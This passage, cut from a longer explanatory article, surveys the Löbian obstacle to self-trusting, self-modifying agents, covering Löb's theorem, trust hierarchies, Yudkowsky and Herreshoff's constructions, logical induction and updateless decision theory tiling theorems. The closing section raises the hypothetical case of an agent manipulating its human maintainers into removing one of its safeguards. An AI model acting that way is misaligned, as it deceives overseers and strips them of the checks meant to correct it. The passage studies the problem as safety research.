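3. In particular, $T \vdash 0=1$, so $T$ is inconsistent.
4. Also, $T \vdash a \rightarrow G$ for every action $a$, so the agent's rule permits everything.

The last line matters most for safety because an agent that could prove that everything it proves is true could also prove false claims, such as that opening all the inlets at once will keep the reservoir from overflowing.

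Limiting trust to statements about the successor's actions doesn't help. If $T$ proved $\Box(b \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G)$ for each action $b$ available to the successor, it would prove $b \rightarrow G$ for all of them, including the disastrous ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

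The theorem rules out certifying a successor by way of general trust in a proof system as strong as the agent's own. An agent can still approve a successor whose behaviour it can verify directly, such as a timer that closes a valve every night. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, overstates the obstacle when it concludes that full certification of a successor is impossible.

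### A chain of weaker successors

A proof system can't prove its own soundness (that everything it proves is true), but a stronger system can. Suppose $T_0$ is plain arithmetic, and $T_1$ is $T_0$ plus axioms saying that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ adds the same axioms about $T_1$, and $T_3$ adds them about $T_2$.

An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in $T_2$. The first agent learns from the successor's code that any action the successor takes has a proof in $T_2$, and uses the extra axioms of $T_3$ to infer that the action meets the goal. In the same way, the successor can approve an agent that uses $T_1$, which can approve an agent that uses $T_0$. The last agent can't approve another like itself, so the chain ends after three successors.

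Starting at a higher level only delays the end. An agent at level 1,000 gets a thousand generations. One could also build a system above all the numbered levels, with axioms for the soundness of every $T_n$. An agent using that system could choose a successor at any numbered level, but it would have to choose a particular $n$, which leaves only finitely many generations after that. Logicians have extended the numbering far past this point, but every descending sequence of levels is still finite.

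When an agent tries to improve itself by building successors, each generation also loses some mathematical ability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* states that a successor can prove only some of what its predecessor could. An example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins in the end. $T_0$ can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. $T_1$ can prove it for all heights, because it can prove that $T_0$ has a proof for every height and that $T_0$'s proofs are correct.

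### Accepting a proof that a proof exists

The simplest repair is to relax the agent's rule for acting. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may act once it has proved a statement $A$. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine can now prove $\Box A$ but not $A$, so it has to retrieve the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. Its programmers could fix this by letting it act on $\Box A$ as well as on $A$.

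That is enough for the assistant, but Weaver gives two cases where it is not enough. In one, the machine proves "$A$ or $\Box A$". Either way $A$ ought to be true, but the machine may be unable to prove either half, so neither rule applies. In the other, the machine needs to prove $A(n)$ for every number $n$, but it has proved only that each case has a proof, or $\forall n\, \Box A(n)$.

We can't build a system that always allows the step from $\forall n\, \Box A(n)$ to $\forall n\, A(n)$. Let $A(n)$ say that $n$ is not the code of a proof of $0=1$. For each $n$, either $A(n)$ is true, in which case $T$ proves it by a short calculation, or $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves $\forall n\, \Box A(n)$. If $T$ also allowed the step to $\forall n\, A(n)$, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem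 rules out.

A more ambitious rule would call an action acceptable if it is safe *or* if $T$ proves that it is acceptable. This rule approves every action, even though it seems to require a proof of safety at some point. For any action, $T$ can prove from the rule that "if $T$ proves this action acceptable, it is acceptable", and by Löb's theorem $T$ then proves that the action is acceptable.

### Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions

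Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for an agent to approve successors indefinitely without dropping below a fixed level of mathematical strength. In both, the agent can't prove that its trust will never run out, although its designers can see that it won't.

The first reverses the chain, using an endless series of systems $U_0, U_1, U_2, \dots$ in which each trusts the *next* one. On its own, this construction is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns a proof in $U_0$ into a proof in $U_1$, and $U_0$ can prove this. Since $U_0$ also trusts $U_1$, it can prove that whatever it proves is true, which amounts to trusting itself.

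To block this argument, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attach a condition to each axiom:

$$\psi(n) \rightarrow (\Box_{n+1} S \rightarrow S)$$

Here $\Box_{n+1}S$ means that $U_{n+1}$ proves $S$, and $\psi(n)$ is the statement that $n$ is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular $n$, the agent can check $\psi(n)$ by calculation, so it can always trust the next system up. But it can't prove that $\psi(n)$ holds for all $n$, so it can't raise all the indices at once.

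The agent can approve its successors, but only by believing that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false and which hardly any mathematician believes. The belief arises because $U_0$ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if $\psi(n)$ held for every $n$. $U_0$ therefore proves that $\psi(n)$ fails for some $n$, which means that ZF is inconsistent.

The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single system for every generation. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number whose value the system can't determine, along with the axioms

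$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box S(\kappa) \rightarrow S(\kappa-1)\big)$$

If a successor proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps, as long as $\kappa > 0$. We can show by induction that the trust axioms, which allow this inference, keep the system consistent. They apply only when $\kappa > 0$, so they are trivially true when $\kappa = 0$. If all the system's axioms are true when $\kappa = n$, so is everything it proves, which makes the trust axioms true when $\kappa = n+1$. The axioms are therefore true however large $\kappa$ is, so designers reasoning from outside the system can conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps.

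The agent can't draw that conclusion itself. If it could prove $\kappa > 0$, it would fully trust its own proofs of statements that don't mention $\kappa$, and would therefore be inconsistent. So its approval of a successor always depends on a condition it can't prove. It is also unclear what $\kappa$ represents, or what it would mean for an agent to believe these axioms about the real world.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the constructions as technical demonstrations that only partly solve the underlying puzzles. They extended the approach to deterministic environments that the agent doesn't fully know, and made what they call a very crude extension to probabilities. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

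### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own solution adds a predicate for assertibility. A statement $A$ is *assertible*, written $\mathrm{As}(A)$, if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular system. His axioms include $A \rightarrow \mathrm{As}(A)$ but not the reverse, $\mathrm{As}(A) \rightarrow A$. He also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

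The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so $\Box A \rightarrow \mathrm{As}(A)$. This resolves both cases above. If the machine has proved "$A$ or $\Box A$", it can infer $\mathrm{As}(A)$, because each half implies it. If it has proved $\forall n\, \Box A(n)$, it can infer that every $A(n)$ is assertible, and another axiom lets it infer that "$A(n)$ for all $n$" is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Programmers who accept those axioms can therefore let the machine act on $\mathrm{As}(A)$.

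This is less odd than believing that set theory is inconsistent, but the machine still cannot infer, as its designers can, that an assertible statement of arithmetic is true. It can only establish that the statement is assertible and act on it because its rule requires it to. The guarantee also covers only arithmetic, so a goal about a reservoir would first need an exact translation into statements about numbers.

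### What triggers the problem

The obstacle arises when an agent reasons about a reasoner at least as strong as itself and has to rely on that reasoner's conclusions without checking each one. The reasoner can be a rewritten version of the agent or a separate machine, like Weaver's assistant, whose builder never changes its own code. An agent can also face this obstacle alone, if it has a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists but that proof of $A$ is too long to write out.

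A program can modify itself without having to check whether it can trust its successor. The program that replaces random characters in its own source file never approves a change, so it has nothing to prove. A pocket calculator, an example from the discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's release, changes its memory with every calculation but doesn't check whether its answers are correct. Another commenter there argued that the agents in the paper differ from existing AI because they can examine how they will reason in future and judge whether it will lead to good decisions, not because they modify themselves.

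An agent doesn't have to be coherent in the strict sense to face the obstacle either. The reservoir agent only sorts outcomes into those that meet its goal and those that don't. It assigns no probabilities and doesn't rank one dry year above another. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, that is therefore no evidence that it avoids the obstacle.

The agent does need a strong form of reflectivity. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard models of knowledge and belief have a similar problem if we read $\Box S$ as "the agent knows $S$" or "the agent believes $S$". The three facts used in the proof of Löb's theorem then become assumptions about the agent: it knows whatever it can derive, it draws the consequences of what it knows, and when it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Many models in game theory, philosophy and computer science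 make all three assumptions. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to its own knowledge, Löb's theorem follows.

The usual models of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true ($\Box S \rightarrow S$), which leads to a contradiction. Models of belief typically add only that the agent never believes a contradiction. This weaker assumption also leads to a contradiction, because it implies $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$, from which Löb's theorem yields $0=1$. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two weaker logics that avoid the theorem and still give a plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief. An actual agent that sometimes fails to draw consequences, or doesn't always know what it believes, doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but its judgements about a successor may be wrong for other reasons.

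### Whether self-modifying agents need proofs

Almost no AI system decides what to do by proving theorems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* pointed out in 2014 that the field's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept that their agents are very far from realistic ones. Yudkowsky compared the work to asking how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Someone who can't answer that question is probably confused about chess, even though the answer isn't a practical chess program.

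Their argument for proofs is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent probability $p$ of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals survive $N$ rewrites with probability $(1-p)^N$. With a billion rewrites, a one-in-a-million risk per rewrite makes failure virtually certain. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein calculated that a risk below one in 100 billion would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Nobody can establish a risk that small by testing a sample of rewrites, especially if we need to know how the agent will behave once it is far more capable than anything we can simulate. Proofs don't accumulate risk in the same way, because if the axioms are true, all the theorems are true, however many there are.

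Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that an agent would need proofs and suggested using *martingales*, a tool from probability theory. Fallenstein worked out one version of the idea. Let $X_t$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of the agent at time $t$, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it can't recover. Suppose that, given the information $I_t$ available at time $t$, the expected quality at any later time $t'$ is never lower than the present quality. Since $X$ is at most 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. Therefore

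$$P(X_{t'} > 0 \mid I_t) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_{t'} \mid I_t] \;\ge\; X_t$$

An agent that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many rewrites it makes. Individual rewrites can be risky as long as the expected gains make up for the risks.

Fallenstein objected that this restates the aim without showing how to achieve it, because nobody had said what $X$ measures or how to keep its expected value from falling. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggests a design in which an agent accepts a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, since tests on past cases provide little evidence about a new situation. Someone replied in the thread that not all statistical tests assume the cases are independent and alike.

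Another commenter pointed out that the risk per rewrite doesn't have to start out tiny if it shrinks quickly. Risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to only about 1.1%. This is correct, but as someone replied, we would need a reason to expect such a steep decline.

Steinhardt also argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove facts about software even though no method works for all programs. An agent could choose rewrites that are easy to analyse and require a proof that each one is safe. Fallenstein replied that this strategy leads to the obstacle. Steinhardt trusted the resulting agent because he believed that a rewrite is safe if there is a proof that it is safe, but the agent can't make that inference about its successors. It also can't analyse in detail a design that its millionth successor will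 produce, so at some point it has to rely on the general principle that each version approves only safe versions.

MIRI's interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked about a person who feels that he could alter himself many times, thinking carefully about each step, and keep his goals. Fallenstein thought this person would probably be wrong, because human brains have changed little in the last five million years compared with how much a self-improving AI might change its own design. Fallenstein also thought that anyone who succeeded would probably use machine-checked proofs.

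Fallenstein's argument is strong if errors are independent and permanent, because ordinary confidence in each rewrite is then far too weak for a billion of them. But an agent that could notice and undo a bad rewrite could take larger risks. Fallenstein accepted this for parts such as image processing, where an agent can recover from a mistake, but not for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals, since an error there could disable the check meant to catch it. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that proofs don't prevent. If $G$ is a poor description of what the designers want, or the agent's model of the world is wrong, the agent could correctly prove that every rewrite achieves $G$ and still carry the same mistake through all of them.

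Later work has often required less than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an estimator that weighs arguments and can revise its conclusions later. If it learns of an argument showing that a second argument for some claim exists, it could update its estimate without seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, because the estimator never permanently commits to the claim.

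### Keeping the top level fixed

A different response is to leave one layer of the system unchanged. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, researcher Abram Demski's 2024 post on tiling, a reader suggested studying systems with a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm stays the same but the abilities it produces could become very powerful. The reader thought it might be easier to show that such a system ends up with desirable properties than to show this for a system that can rewrite every part of itself.

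A commenter on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's release had proposed something similar in 2013, with fixed algorithms for thinking and deciding and a changeable store of beliefs. The commenter also noticed a flaw in this design, which is that a goal written into the fixed part has meaning only in terms of the agent's beliefs, and those can change. If the reservoir agent came to believe that water on the road outside doesn't count as an overflow, its goal would change in practice even though its code had not.

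Demski also objected that if we don't understand the algorithms that training produces, we can't rule out that the system contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. The reader answered that any guarantee worth relying on would have to show that such agents can't get out of control. That may be true, but it makes the guarantee much harder to obtain.

If the agent's top level is fixed, the agent never has to approve a new proof system for itself. But an agent that acts only on proofs could still have reason to build a separate machine that reasons as it does, and it would then face the same gap between $\Box S$ and $S$. The designers would have to restrict what it can build as well as what it can edit.

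Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks it is better to prove properties of the whole system, and check what happens when the assumptions hold only roughly, than to prove a safety condition for every action. He also finds the solutions for agents that reason with probabilities less suspicious. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to these agents.

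## Checking whether an agent that reasons with probabilities can trust itself

In 2013, Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails if we replace proof with high probability. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that an agent gives to the statement $S$, and suppose the agent can reason about $P$. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, an agent that can prove "if $P(S)$ is at least 90%, then $S$ is true" could also prove $S$. If this version held, an agent that trusted its own confident beliefs would have the same problem as one that trusts its own proofs.

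### Where Löb's theorem breaks down

A counterexample takes only a few lines. Let $F$ be the statement $0=1$.

1. The agent can prove that $F$ is false, so it can also prove that it gives "not $F$" a probability close to 100%.
2. It knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, so it can prove that $P(F)$ is below 90%.
3. This makes "$P(F)$ is at least 90%" provably false. A false statement implies everything, so the agent can prove "if $P(F)$ is at least 90%, then $F$ is true".
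4. If the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the agent could now prove $0=1$.

A consistent agent can't prove $0=1$, so the probabilistic version must be wrong. A consistent proof system fails at step 2 because it can prove that $0=1$ is false but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, can't prove that it will never prove $0=1$.

Löb's own proof relies on the fact that if $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves that it proves $A$. This step fails for an agent that reasons with probabilities, because only a slightly weaker, approximate version of it holds. If $P(A)$ is at least 90%, the agent can be almost certain that $P(A)$ is at least 89.9%, or 89.99%, but not that it is at least 90%. The proof needs "if $P(L)$ is at least 90%, then $S$", but the approximate version gives only "if $P(L)$ is at least 90.1%, then $S$".

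The blur also protects the agent from paradox. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would have no sensible probability to give the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%", because any answer below 30% makes the sentence true and any other answer makes it false. With a little blur, the agent can give a probability very close to 30% and remain unsure whether it is below 30%.

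All of this removes an argument against self-trust but doesn't supply one for it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced a theory of this kind, warned that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked through the case of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Demski and colleagues likewise note that Armstrong didn't prove that any agent would trust its successors. Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that the theorem underlies some results about how agents that reason by proof can cooperate, and that these results don't carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities.

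### Probabilities for mathematical facts

To judge a successor, an agent has to estimate things it could work out given enough time, such as what a given program will do after a million steps. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent agent must already be as sure of it as of $1+1=2$.

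Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the requirement. A Dutch book argument rules out every guaranteed loss, but a bookmaker who has calculated more digits of π than the agent can always arrange one. Garrabrant and colleagues demand only that nobody can exploit the agent *easily*, which they make precise with a market:

- Each mathematical statement is a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for the statement on day $n$ is the share's price that day.
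- A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.
- A *logical inductor* is an agent whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

They prove that a computable algorithm can do this. It combines the traders into one large trader, and on day $n$ it searches for prices at which that trader could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the statements turn out. The trader's total gains therefore stay below \$1.

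A logical inductor learns any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. If it kept underpricing a series of theorems that are easy to list but slow to prove, a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor also learns to give a probability near 1 to the claim that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than $f(n)$ symbols. But it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents could check any particular case but not all of them at once.

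### What a logical inductor believes about its own future

Statements about the agent's own prices are also mathematical statements, so the market prices them too. A logical inductor estimates its own current probabilities with an error that shrinks towards zero. Given a series of sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day $n$ will be below 80 cents", its prices for them converge on 80 cents.

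Its present beliefs also match what it expects to believe later. For a later day $m$,

$$P_n(\phi) \approx \mathbb{E}_n[P_m(\phi)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is its expectation on day $n$. This isn't yet trust, as an example in Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, makes clear. Suppose an agent gives $\phi$ a probability of 50% today. It expects to find out tomorrow whether $\phi$ is true, and then to believe the opposite. Its expected belief for tomorrow is 50%, so the equation holds, but it would be mad to rely on tomorrow's belief.

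The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the inductor learns that it will later consider $\phi$ more than 95% likely, it raises its probability for $\phi$ to at least about 95% now, even if it had considered $\phi$ unlikely. A proof-based agent could not trust its own conclusions in this general way.

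As written, the formula is slightly too strong. Let $\phi$ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the agent learns that its later probability will be 50% or more, it knows that $\phi$ is false, and it should give $\phi$ a probability of zero. The actual theorem in *Logical Induction* therefore gives the agent only blurred information about its later belief:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_\delta(P_m(\phi_n) > p)\big] \;\gtrsim\; p\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(P_m(\phi_n) > p)\big]$$

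Here $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it isn't, and $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta$ rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a width of $\delta$ instead of jumping at $p$. The agent can trust its later self in ordinary cases and still guess better than its later self on paradoxes.

The theorem holds in the limit as $n$ grows, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the bounds on how quickly this happens are poor. So we can't conclude from it that a particular inductor trusts itself after a thousand days. The theorem also covers only the algorithm's trust in its later *beliefs*. Since the algorithm makes no decisions, the result doesn't show whether an agent should trust its later *choices*.

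### Counterfactual mugging

An agent can fully trust its later beliefs and still want to stop its later self from acting on them. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent \$100 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. The agent knows these rules in advance.

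| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −\$10 | +\$100 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = \$45 |
| Refuse on heads | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |

Before the toss, an agent that cares only about money wants to be one that pays if the coin lands heads. But once it sees heads and updates, it knows it can't win the \$100. It can only lose \$10 or lose nothing, so it refuses to pay. Omega can predict this refusal, so the agent gets nothing on tails either.

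This agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility at both times. It always ranks outcomes by the same amounts of money, and its belief that the coin landed heads is correct. But before the toss, it would pay up to \$45 to replace its decision rule with one that pays on heads.

Updating doesn't normally cause this trouble. In an ordinary gamble, what the agent does on heads affects only what it gets on heads. If $a_H$ and $a_T$ are its actions on heads and tails, the value of a policy is

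$$\tfrac12\,u_H(a_H) + \tfrac12\,u_T(a_T)$$

and the agent maximizes the sum by maximizing each part separately, which is what an updating agent does. In counterfactual mugging, the second part is $u_T(a_H)$. The agent's action on heads affects both parts, but once it has seen heads, it ignores one of them.

Paying can still be the better policy when Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega predicts correctly only 60% of the time, paying is worth $-5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 25$ dollars before the toss, and refusing is worth $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 20$. The same problem can arise when someone else's behaviour depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, as in deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if the other side expects the agent to carry it out, but an updating agent has no reason to do so once the threat has failed.

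The example shows that the updating rule doesn't tile, because an agent that follows the rule and expects the toss would want to stop following it. This is true even if, as many people think, handing over \$10 for nothing is absurd.

### Updateless decision theory

In 2009, Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Let $p$ be the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before any observations, and let $\pi^*$ be its policy. When it observes $o$, the first version, UDT 1.0, picks

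$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

The operator $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest value. The expectation uses the prior, so after seeing heads the agent still counts the \$100 it would get on tails, and it pays.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it presses green in the other round, pressing red looks better in this one. It can reason this way in both rounds and end up with \$5. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies instead of single actions and picks green both times.

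UDT can still learn from evidence, and it departs from ordinary updating only when the payoffs give it a reason to. In Demski and colleagues' variant of the mugging, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent watches some practice tosses. If Omega asks what the agent would do on heads after those same tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the chance of heads and pays only if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays.

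### Trust as not wanting to interfere

To prove that such an agent would keep its decision rule, Demski and colleagues first define trust. They divide an agent's life into moments, each with one decision. The agent at one moment *trusts* its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self, given the opportunity. Trust depends on the list of possible modifications, so an agent that can't change anything trusts itself trivially. An agent can also trust a later self that it expects to do badly, if no available change would help.

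Here, a policy is a table with one entry for each observation. A *self-modifying action* overwrites some of the entries. Each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. Suppose that before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that forces it to pay on heads. The double is flipping the same switch with its wire cut. If the agent's table has the entries "flip the switch" before the toss and "refuse" on heads, its *effective policy* is to flip the disconnected switch and pay on heads. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

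These actions are simpler than real edits because they always work and can't depend on what the table already contains. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, a 2025 follow-up paper drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the case of the Mars rover that damages its own computer by hitting a rock.

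### The theorems for whole policies

Theorem 1 shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming *Policy Fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Expected utility may depend on whether an agent walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++. The theorem follows almost immediately, because for any policy that involves self-modification, the effective policy achieves the same utility without it. UDT 1.1 would already pay on heads, so it gains nothing from the switch.

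Fairness excludes some common reasons for rewriting a program. For example, if a rewrite saves money by making the same decisions with less electricity, two policies with the same behaviour have different utilities. The theorem therefore covers an agent's wish to change what it will do, but not a wish to do the same thing more cheaply. An agent that "never strictly prefers" to modify itself may also be indifferent, and might then do so because it has no reason not to.

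Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses everything in a single step, so the agent never has to trust itself at another time. A real agent also couldn't choose this way, because even with only 300 possible observations and two actions for each, it would have to compare $2^{300}$ policies, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

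Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0, which decides one entry at a time. The theorem still assumes Policy Fairness and adds *Policy Coordination*, which requires that if some other policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each single action from that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation. The red and green buttons violate this condition. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but an agent that expects to press red in the other round sees green as the worse action. It would have a reason to modify itself so that its other choice must be green.

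With both assumptions, the proof is short. The effective policy is exactly as good as the actual one, so by Policy Coordination each of the effective policy's actions looks at least as good as the agent's own, including where the agent was about to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues concede that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The agent trusts itself because they assumed it never falls into a coordination trap, not because it reasoned about how it decides.

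### Theorem 3 and the value of an unknown choice

Theorem 3 makes UDT 1.0 do that reasoning. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action overwrites exactly one entry, other than its own, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modification is worth the same as its harmless double in the case where the agent would take the forced action anyway.
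- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for another situation. If the agent assumes only that its other action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it must expect at least as much utility as it would from the pair itself.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the action its rule picks in the other situation is the one that belongs to the best pair.
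- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that whatever it does will be what UDT 1.0 picks, though it may not know which action that is.

Let $x$ range over actions that aren't self-modifying. Let $V(x,y)$ be the expected utility of doing $x$ now and $y$ in the other situation, and let $V(x)$ be the expected utility of doing $x$ when the agent assumes nothing about the other situation. Let $m$ be a self-modification that forces the agent to do $y_0$ in the other situation, and let $\hat m$ be its double.

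1. $V(m) = V(\hat m, y_0)$, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. $V(\hat m, y_0) \le \max_{x,y} V(x,y)$, since no pair beats the best pair.
3. $\max_{x,y} V(x,y) \le \max_x V(x, \text{the action from the best pair})$, by Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The right-hand side equals $\max_x V(x, \text{whatever my rule picks})$, by Action Coordination.
5. That equals $\max_x V(x)$, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, because the agent was already certain that it would do what its rule picks.

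So $m$ is never better than the best ordinary action. This is an improvement because the agent approves its later choice based on a general description of how it will choose.

The weak point is line 3. Suppose an agent will face a choice between $A$, which it values at 0.9, and $B$, which it values at 0.5. It hasn't finished comparing them and thinks there is an 80% chance that its calculation will select $A$. It might then value "whatever my calculation selects" at $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. It values forcing $A$ at 0.9, so it would rather hard-wire $A$ than trust itself. This agent violates Faith in Joint Argmax, which would require it to value its unknown choice at 0.9 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say the assumption almost violates the principle that an agent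 shouldn't have to predict its later self.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption. It lets the agent undervalue its unknown choice by up to $\varepsilon$, which is 0.08 in the example. The error passes through the other lines unchanged, so no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than $\varepsilon$. The paper then argues that if an agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error shrinks to zero, given further conditions on the environment or on how much the agent explores. But a small average error is less reassuring here than in most learning problems, because an agent that permanently rewrites itself during an early, large error may not benefit from the later rounds.

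Limited Self-Modification is just as far from practice, because one instruction in a language model's notes file can change its response to thousands of later requests, and new weights can change its response to all of them. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could allow larger edits, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

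### Combining the two approaches

Using logical induction with UDT creates a problem, even though it seems like the obvious way to handle an agent's uncertainty about what its own calculation will select. UDT acts on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. If the agent made commitments based on those beliefs, it would still be bound by them after its beliefs improved.

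Size is also a problem, because UDT has to consider every state of knowledge the agent might reach. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time, and a statement listing all its later probabilities would be far longer than any of them. Martín Soto and Demski added conditions that make some version of UDT possible, but by Demski's account it wasn't a very good version, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. *seeking collaborators* reports a limited tiling result for a different decision theory based on logical induction.

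### What each result requires

The theorems make different demands on the three properties:

| Result | Coherence | Reflectivity | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust of a logical inductor | Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit; no preferences needed | Estimates of its own later probabilities | None |
| Theorem 1 (UDT 1.1) | One utility function and one prior | Evaluating "my policy is π" for every policy | Edits with known and certain effects |
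| Theorem 2 (UDT 1.0) | As in theorem 1, with no coordination traps | Evaluating "I do *a* when I observe *o*" | As in theorem 1 |
| Theorem 3 (UDT 1.0) | As in theorem 1, with no expected coordination traps | Certainty about its own decision rule, and near-exact knowledge of what its choices are worth | Edits to one entry at a time |

The three tiling theorems don't apply to the language models tested so far, because those models' choices fit a utility function only approximately. The theorems also don't cover an agent whose utility function might change from one moment to the next, because they all use a single $u$ and a single $p$ throughout.

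### Self-trust without self-modification

An agent that distrusts its later choices can often influence them from outside, so whether it trusts itself still matters even if a developer blocks every way it could edit itself. In the mugging, an updating agent with no access to its own code could leave a \$20 deposit with a friend before the toss and agree that the friend keeps it if the agent refuses to pay on heads. When the coin lands heads, paying costs \$10 and refusing costs \$20, so the agent pays, though its code is unchanged and it would have refused without the deposit.

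Demski and colleagues point out the more worrying possibility that an agent wanting to remove one of its safeguards could manipulate the humans who maintain it into doing so. So even a developer who has ruled out direct edits has reason to ask whether the agent would want its later self to be different. Demski and colleagues also recommend asking in case the developer has overlooked a way for the agent to modify itself.

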